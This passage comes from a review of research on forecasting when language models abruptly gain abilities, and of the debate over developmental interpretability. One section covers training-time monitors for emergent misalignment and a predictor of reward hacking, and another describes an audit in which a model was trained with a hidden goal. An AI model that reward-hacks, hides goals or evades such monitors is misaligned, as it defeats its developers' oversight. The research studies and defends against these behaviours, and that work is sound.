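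Snell and colleagues tested these forecasts on larger models that already existed, although they left those models out of the fit. They also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a model trained in the same way would begin to improve at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they couldn't check this because no such model existed.

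Researchers can use fine-tuning to anticipate an ability only if they have already named it and collected examples of it. The method also doesn't examine the network's internals, and Snell and colleagues don't know whether it speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability that was already there. It doesn't require an abrupt onset, so it could work just as well on an ability that stays hidden for a long time and then improves slowly.

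### Runs that turn out differently

All these methods assume that models with the same size, data and loss will have the same abilities. Zhao and colleagues show why this assumption can fail for a single run. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. When 90% of the other training sentences favoured the grammatical rule, most six-layer models scored 100% on sentences that distinguished the two rules, but some that differed only in their random seed scored zero.

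In their addition experiments, the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually with model size. Success became possible abruptly at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, but most runs at those sizes still failed. A developer who trained one model of each size might see a jump only at a much larger size and mistake that size for the smallest one that can learn the task.

The loss on general text showed no such splits. Its distribution across the partly reset copies of the Qwen model had a single smooth peak, even though their exam results fell into clusters. If half of all runs acquire an ability, and a forecaster knows only what the runs have in common, a yes-or-no forecast will be wrong half the time. The forecaster can at best give a probability, and checking it takes many runs.

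The models were small or partly reset, so these results don't show how often large models vary like this. But when runs do diverge, a sign inside the network could be especially useful, because it might distinguish runs whose behavior looks identical.

### A forecast for each run

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, comes closest to a properly scored forecast of this kind. It uses the fact that an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. He dated the warning to when a first-layer head's attention to the previous token passed a fixed threshold, and the onset to when the model could clearly predict repeated sequences.

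The models acquired this ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order of the warnings matched the order of the onsets with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss achieved the same correlation but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice. A high correlation is therefore poor evidence of forecasting, because a rule that only detects the change as it happens will also put the runs in the right order.

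Howe also trained models that couldn't acquire the ability, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. This made it possible to count false alarms. Howe then fixed the rules in advance and applied them to new settings.

| Test | Onset within the predicted interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, same settings | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
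| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Language that rewards attention to the previous token | Not reported | 10 of 10 |
| New learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 | None |

The fourth test was designed to make the method fail. It used a language in which previous-token heads were useful for another reason, so they formed even in ten models that couldn't learn induction, and the method gave a false alarm for all ten. These heads are therefore a reliable warning only if researchers know what else could cause them to form. A stricter rule, which also required a slight improvement in the model's predictions, gave no false alarms for those ten models and a median of 1,900 steps' notice for the models that did learn induction.

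The original interval was 300 steps wide, whereas the onsets in the 30 models were spread over 1,750 steps, so the warning removed most of the uncertainty about the onset in any one run. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the warning and the onset. Howe found that the warning came at a roughly constant fraction of the time to onset, about 84%, and revised the rule to predict an onset between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the warning. The revised rule holds up better when the settings change, but it is much less precise. For a warning at step 5,500, its interval is 1,375 steps wide.

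If the same fraction held in a large model, an ability that appeared on day 10 of training could be predicted about a day and a half ahead, and one that appeared on day 60 about nine days ahead. There is no good reason yet to expect the fraction to hold. Howe found it after looking at 80 runs, and then tested it on only five new ones. Five successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate as low as 55%. The paper also reports no false alarms across 33 models that couldn't acquire the ability, when the right version of the rule is used for each language. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 9%, which would produce about 86 false warnings in the example with 1,000 signals.

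Howe also examined released checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, and the previous-token head formed before the ability in all three. For example, an OLMo-2 model had the head but not the ability after a billion tokens, and had both at the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion tokens. This supports the same order of events in larger models trained on ordinary text, but the checkpoints are far too widely spaced to test predictions of when the ability will appear.

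### Accurate detection without much notice

Researchers also monitor training for harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Every ten steps, they measured how far each model's activations had moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. From these movements, they estimated how often the model would give misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the estimate exceeded 6%.

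On datasets not used to build it, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones. But in the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the bad behaviour in four, after it in four, and at the same checkpoint in the other 16, so the median warning time was zero steps.

Such a monitor is still useful, because reading activations takes less compute than testing every checkpoint by generating and grading answers. Nghiem and colleagues propose using it to decide when to run those tests. However, nearly half of the checkpoints in their evaluation were dangerous. If only one in 100 were, the same error rates would produce about two false alarms for every correct one.

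Barez and colleagues also describe a model that predicts reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well in training while its answers get worse. The model uses signs such as how uncertain the automatic grader is and how varied the answers are. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly 82% of the time. That is much better than chance, but developers can't tell from this figure how many false alarms they would have to accept to catch most real cases.

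### Abilities that nobody expected

No internal sign appears to have given advance warning of an unanticipated ability in a large model. Howe's forecasts come closest to meeting the requirements for a warning, but they concern very small models and an ability that researchers had already studied for years. Barez and colleagues consider forecasts of broader transitions underdeveloped. They add that the local learning coefficient, which Hoogland and colleagues used to divide training into stages, has not yet predicted a transition in advance.

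A warning sign for unexpected abilities would have to work without knowledge of the mechanism behind them, and Howe's grokking experiments give some reason for caution about such signs. One general measure of a network's internal structure, which didn't use the correct answers to the task, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But on new runs it raised false alarms, and it turned out to respond mostly to changes Howe had deliberately made to the training. On another set of grokking tasks, no method kept false alarms to 5%, because some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than networks that were about to generalise.

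Developers usually train a large model only once, so they also lack comparable runs in which the ability can't form. Howe suggests building a library of such runs by removing the relevant training data or changing the architecture. These runs could show how often a sign appears without the ability following, but developers would first have to decide which ability to block.

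## What researchers conclude about where to look

The experiments don't establish what share of learning is abrupt, but several researchers have explained why they chose to study what they do. Their opinions are some evidence, because researchers know a lot about what has failed as well as what has succeeded in their field. But opinions are weaker evidence than a measurement, since people tend to think well of the line of research they have chosen.

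### Transitions as the events that organise learning

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) sets out the research agenda of Timaeus, an organisation that studies how structure forms in networks during training. Hoogland and colleagues expect much of that structure to emerge through phase transitions, and hope to explain a trained network by understanding the transitions that produced it. The agenda relies on singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that the local learning coefficient comes from.

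The theory gives a reason to expect sudden changes, at least in an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of the weights and updates their probabilities as data arrive. Järviniemi (2024), in *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, explains that such a learner favours regions with a low loss, but also regions that contain many almost equally good settings. After $n$ examples, the probability of a region is roughly proportional to $e^{-F}$, where

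$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n.$$

Here $L$ is the lowest average loss in the region and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient. Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A, but a coefficient 5 higher. A is more probable until about 4,170 examples, when B overtakes it. The probability of B rises from 10% to 90% over about 500 examples, which is 12% of the number needed for B to overtake A. If the coefficients differ by 50 instead, B overtakes A at about 54,500 examples, and the same rise takes only 0.9% of that number. If they differ by 0.5, there is hardly a transition. In this theory, a larger change in complexity therefore makes the transition sharper relative to the number of examples before it.

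Language models don't learn the way the idealised learner does, because gradient descent can't jump to a distant region. Järviniemi describes a toy experiment in which ordinary training showed sharp drops in loss along with changes in the coefficient, but the researchers couldn't find all of the idealised learner's transitions.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who co-wrote the agenda, commented that it was too early to know how many transitions a large language model goes through. If there are many, he expected them to vary in size. Researchers would find the largest first, because these change how the whole network computes, and would need better tools to find the rest. He counted the formation of induction heads among the large transitions and the point at which a network starts to store several features in the same neurons among the small ones. Researchers had seen the latter happen abruptly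 only in toy models.

If Murfet is right, the well-known transitions are the first examples from a long series, and researchers will find more as their tools improve. But a failure to find small transitions could always mean that the tools aren't good enough yet. Murfet did describe one way the programme could fail. There might be a few large transitions and then a gap, with everything that matters for safety happening in transitions too small to be practical to study.

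Nanda and Lieberum reached a similar view from experiments on small networks in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022). They called phase changes "surprisingly common" and speculated that they occur in any circuit made of several parts that work together. This is probably the best general argument for the position, since most mechanisms that researchers have described have several parts. But the delay nearly vanishes when the parts already half work, so the argument doesn't show how many circuits in a language model form abruptly. Nanda and Lieberum called the extension beyond toy settings more speculative. In a follow-up paper, Nanda and colleagues emphasised the continuous changes underneath changes that only seem discontinuous.

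### Diffuse learning, or too many transitions to matter

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued the opposite in comments on Järviniemi's dialogue, noting that his confidence and familiarity were low. He expected the behaviours that matter most for safety to be learned diffusely, across a large fraction of the weights. He thought this learning either wouldn't look like a phase transition or would consist of "a huge number of tiny phase transitions" that average out into something messier.

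His argument starts from the fact that performance on anything complicated is an average over many S-shaped curves. To find clean transitions, researchers would first have to divide the model or the behaviour into the right parts, and he saw no reason to assume that such parts exist. He also thought that a partial account, such as one that explains a third of an effect, wouldn't be enough to act on. If researchers only want to know when a model becomes able to do something, they can test it at each checkpoint without any theory.

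One of Murfet's own examples gives this some support. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which many attention heads in a controlled setting gradually came to behave like induction heads. The heads' contributions were roughly additive, and the sharp change appeared only in their total.

Murfet replied that Timaeus had been working on the problem of too many simultaneous transitions by measuring parts of a model separately. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have since estimated the learning coefficient for individual attention heads in a two-layer model. Heads with the same function followed similar curves, and the method revealed a previously undescribed circuit for common token sequences. However, it requires a lot of computing power, and researchers have shown it to work only on toy models. They also can't use it to answer Greenblatt's main point until they apply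 it to the kind of behaviour he had in mind.

### Disagreements about facts and about value

This dispute is partly due to different units. Järviniemi replied that he expected most transitions to take relatively few training steps, while Greenblatt thought that all the known ones took up a fairly high share of training on a logarithmic scale, perhaps over 5%. Both can be right about the same event. In the original experiments, induction heads formed while the number of training tokens doubled. In a run as long as Pythia's, the same window would cover 5.8% of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, but only 0.9% of the steps.

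They also differed on what causes the S-shaped curves. Greenblatt thought that parts that need each other were enough to explain the stages in Timaeus's small language model. Murfet answered that in 2023 he had used the formula above to predict a less obvious kind of stage, in which the loss stays fairly constant while the coefficient falls, and his team then found such stages. This counts in the theory's favour, although he predicted the type of event but not its timing. Greenblatt accepted that the theory made some non-trivial correct predictions but said this didn't show it was useful.

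Whether the important behaviours can be traced to particular parts of a model is an empirical question, and neither side had evidence from a large model. The two sides disagree less about the number of transitions. If a behaviour is learned through thousands of tiny transitions, Murfet and Greenblatt would both expect the same smooth curve. Murfet would take that as a reason to build finer instruments, and Greenblatt as a reason to work on something else.

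Murfet and Greenblatt still disagreed about the value of the research. Murfet argued that a theory confirmed by a few experiments supports far more conclusions than the same experiments would without it. Greenblatt was more sceptical of fundamental science that lacks a clear path to use, but he thought the field deserved time and suited some people well, and that its share of investment was "maybe a bit high" but not crazy. That investment is small, since *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a survey of safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work on it full time.

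Greenblatt and Murfet came close to agreeing on a test. Greenblatt said he would change his mind considerably if the theory noticeably improved predictions of how models behave later. Murfet conceded that the theory should be judged by its results, and that it had yet to produce them.

### Training history without the transitions

On a third view, how often transitions occur matters much less. In a 2023 essay, Naomi Saphra, who later helped develop POLCA, advised researchers who believe they have explained a model to check whether the explanation still makes sense at checkpoints from early and late in training. This takes little effort and works whether the change between checkpoints was sudden or slow. The Timaeus researchers said the main difference between her proposal and theirs was their emphasis on phase transitions.

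*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, argues that researchers should ask why a model developed a behaviour, as well as how the finished model produces it. Its best example is neurons that respond to one particular class of input, which once seemed a promising way to understand networks. Later work found that these neurons harmed performance, and then that they were left over from early training. Someone who studied only the finished network could easily have mistaken them for the mechanism behind its behaviour.

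They propose to judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, then intervene when training is going wrong, and finally design training that reliably produces what they want. Memorisation is one of the areas where they see the most progress, and none of that progress depends on a sudden transition. Researchers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text seen late in training. The first experiments found no such effect, but better methods later confirmed the prediction. Partly trained checkpoints were also a better guide than smaller, fully trained models to what the final model would memorise.

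Biderman and colleagues admit that prediction alone isn't understanding, because a curve fitted to past runs may predict well without explaining anything. They also consider the objection, from people who work on safety, that there is no time to wait for deeper understanding when companies are already releasing models. They agree that short-term fixes are often necessary, but argue that many failures keep coming back because developers patch behaviours without learning where they came from.

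Their argument supports studying training, but we can't tell from it which parts to study first. Their examples of mechanisms inside language models also rely heavily on transitions, including those in which induction heads and BERT's grammatical attention form. They value the work on induction heads because researchers kept following the heads after the jump. Later studies found that in-context learning can fade after it emerges, and that models rely less on induction heads once they have memorised a task.

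### Choosing tractable cases on purpose

Barez and colleagues compare six approaches to interpretability. Three of them bear on this choice, and the survey rates them as follows.

| Approach | Main aim | Expected time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Help with safety without complete understanding | Short | High | Medium |
| Developmental | Explain how representations, mechanisms and abilities form | Long | Low | Unknown |
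| Across time | Predict and control behaviour through training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |

The ratings are judgements. The last row describes the programme of Biderman and colleagues, and Barez, Biderman and Saphra co-wrote both papers, so the survey isn't an independent assessment of that programme. The survey also says that developmental interpretability mainly seeks scientific explanation, whereas *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* says that researchers in the field hope to predict dangerous capabilities and intervene early. A well-understood toy model can satisfy someone who wants explanations, but not someone who wants warnings.

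All three approaches involve choosing cases that are easy to study, and some of their proponents say so. Murfet explained that Timaeus had picked cases where it could check the developmental stages by other means, because it was still testing whether the learning coefficient measures anything real. Another comment on the agenda recommended induction heads because they appear in models small enough to train many times. These are good reasons to start with easy cases, provided that researchers later apply the tested methods to harder ones.

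Pragmatic researchers choose what Barez and colleagues call proxy tasks, which they can study in today's models and which resemble a problem they expect in future ones. In one case, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it. Because the organisers had planted the goal, they could check the teams' answers. Sudden transitions appeal to researchers because they also provide a clear ground truth, but this exercise provided one without a transition. However, a planted goal may be easier or harder to find than one that develops on its own.

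The literature seems to concentrate on a few transitions. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* names induction heads as one of two main motivating examples. Biderman and colleagues call them arguably the best-studied mechanism in language models, and Barez and colleagues use them as the case study in three chapters. These examples give only an impression of the field. To measure the concentration properly, someone would have to take a broad sample of papers on training and record which change each one examines, how long the change took, and whether the researchers knew it was abrupt before they chose it.

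### What one more study would teach

Suppose that a study costs $c$ months of work and has a probability $p$ of reaching a definite answer, and that the answer applies to a share $s$ of what models learn. Its value per month is then roughly

$$V = \frac{p\,s}{c}.$$

In an invented example, a study of a sudden transition takes 6 months and has a 60% chance of a definite answer, while a study of a gradually learned ability takes 12 months and has a 20% chance. The transition study is six times as likely to produce an answer per month of work. The study of the gradually learned ability is the better choice only if its answer applies to more than six times as much of what models learn.

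Suppose that a tenth of learning is abrupt and the rest is gradual. If mechanisms work in the same way however quickly they form, both studies' answers apply equally widely, and the transition study is six times better value. If each answer applies to all learning of the kind studied and to no other, the gradual study is better value, because its answer applies to nine times as much. But if its answer applies to only half of gradual learning, say to abilities that follow a rule but not to facts, it applies to only four and a half times as much, and the transition study is better value again. So even someone who is sure that most learning is gradual can't choose between the studies without knowing how far their findings transfer.

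The share $s$ should also include only what researchers don't already know. They learned a great deal from the first study of induction heads and would probably learn much less from another, however likely it was to succeed. It might be more useful to study an abrupt change in something other than attention, or a gradually learned ability that follows a simple rule. Researchers would have a reasonable chance of explaining such an ability and could compare the result with what they know about transitions. Another attempt to read a model's stored facts neuron by neuron looks less promising, though the earlier attempt produced evidence against one simple explanation, and a definite negative result should count towards $p$.

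Researchers can also make gradual learning easier to study by comparing training runs that start from the same checkpoint, as with injected facts. Barez and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which runs restarted early with different random noise could reach quite different solutions, while runs restarted later usually reached closely related ones. This shows roughly when the outcome becomes fixed, even if no score jumps at that point. These experiments require saved checkpoints and the means to continue training, which Barez and colleagues say are still hard to get.

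If the aim is early warning, the share $s$ matters very little, and a study's value depends on whether a warning sign found at one transition also works for the ability developers are worried about.
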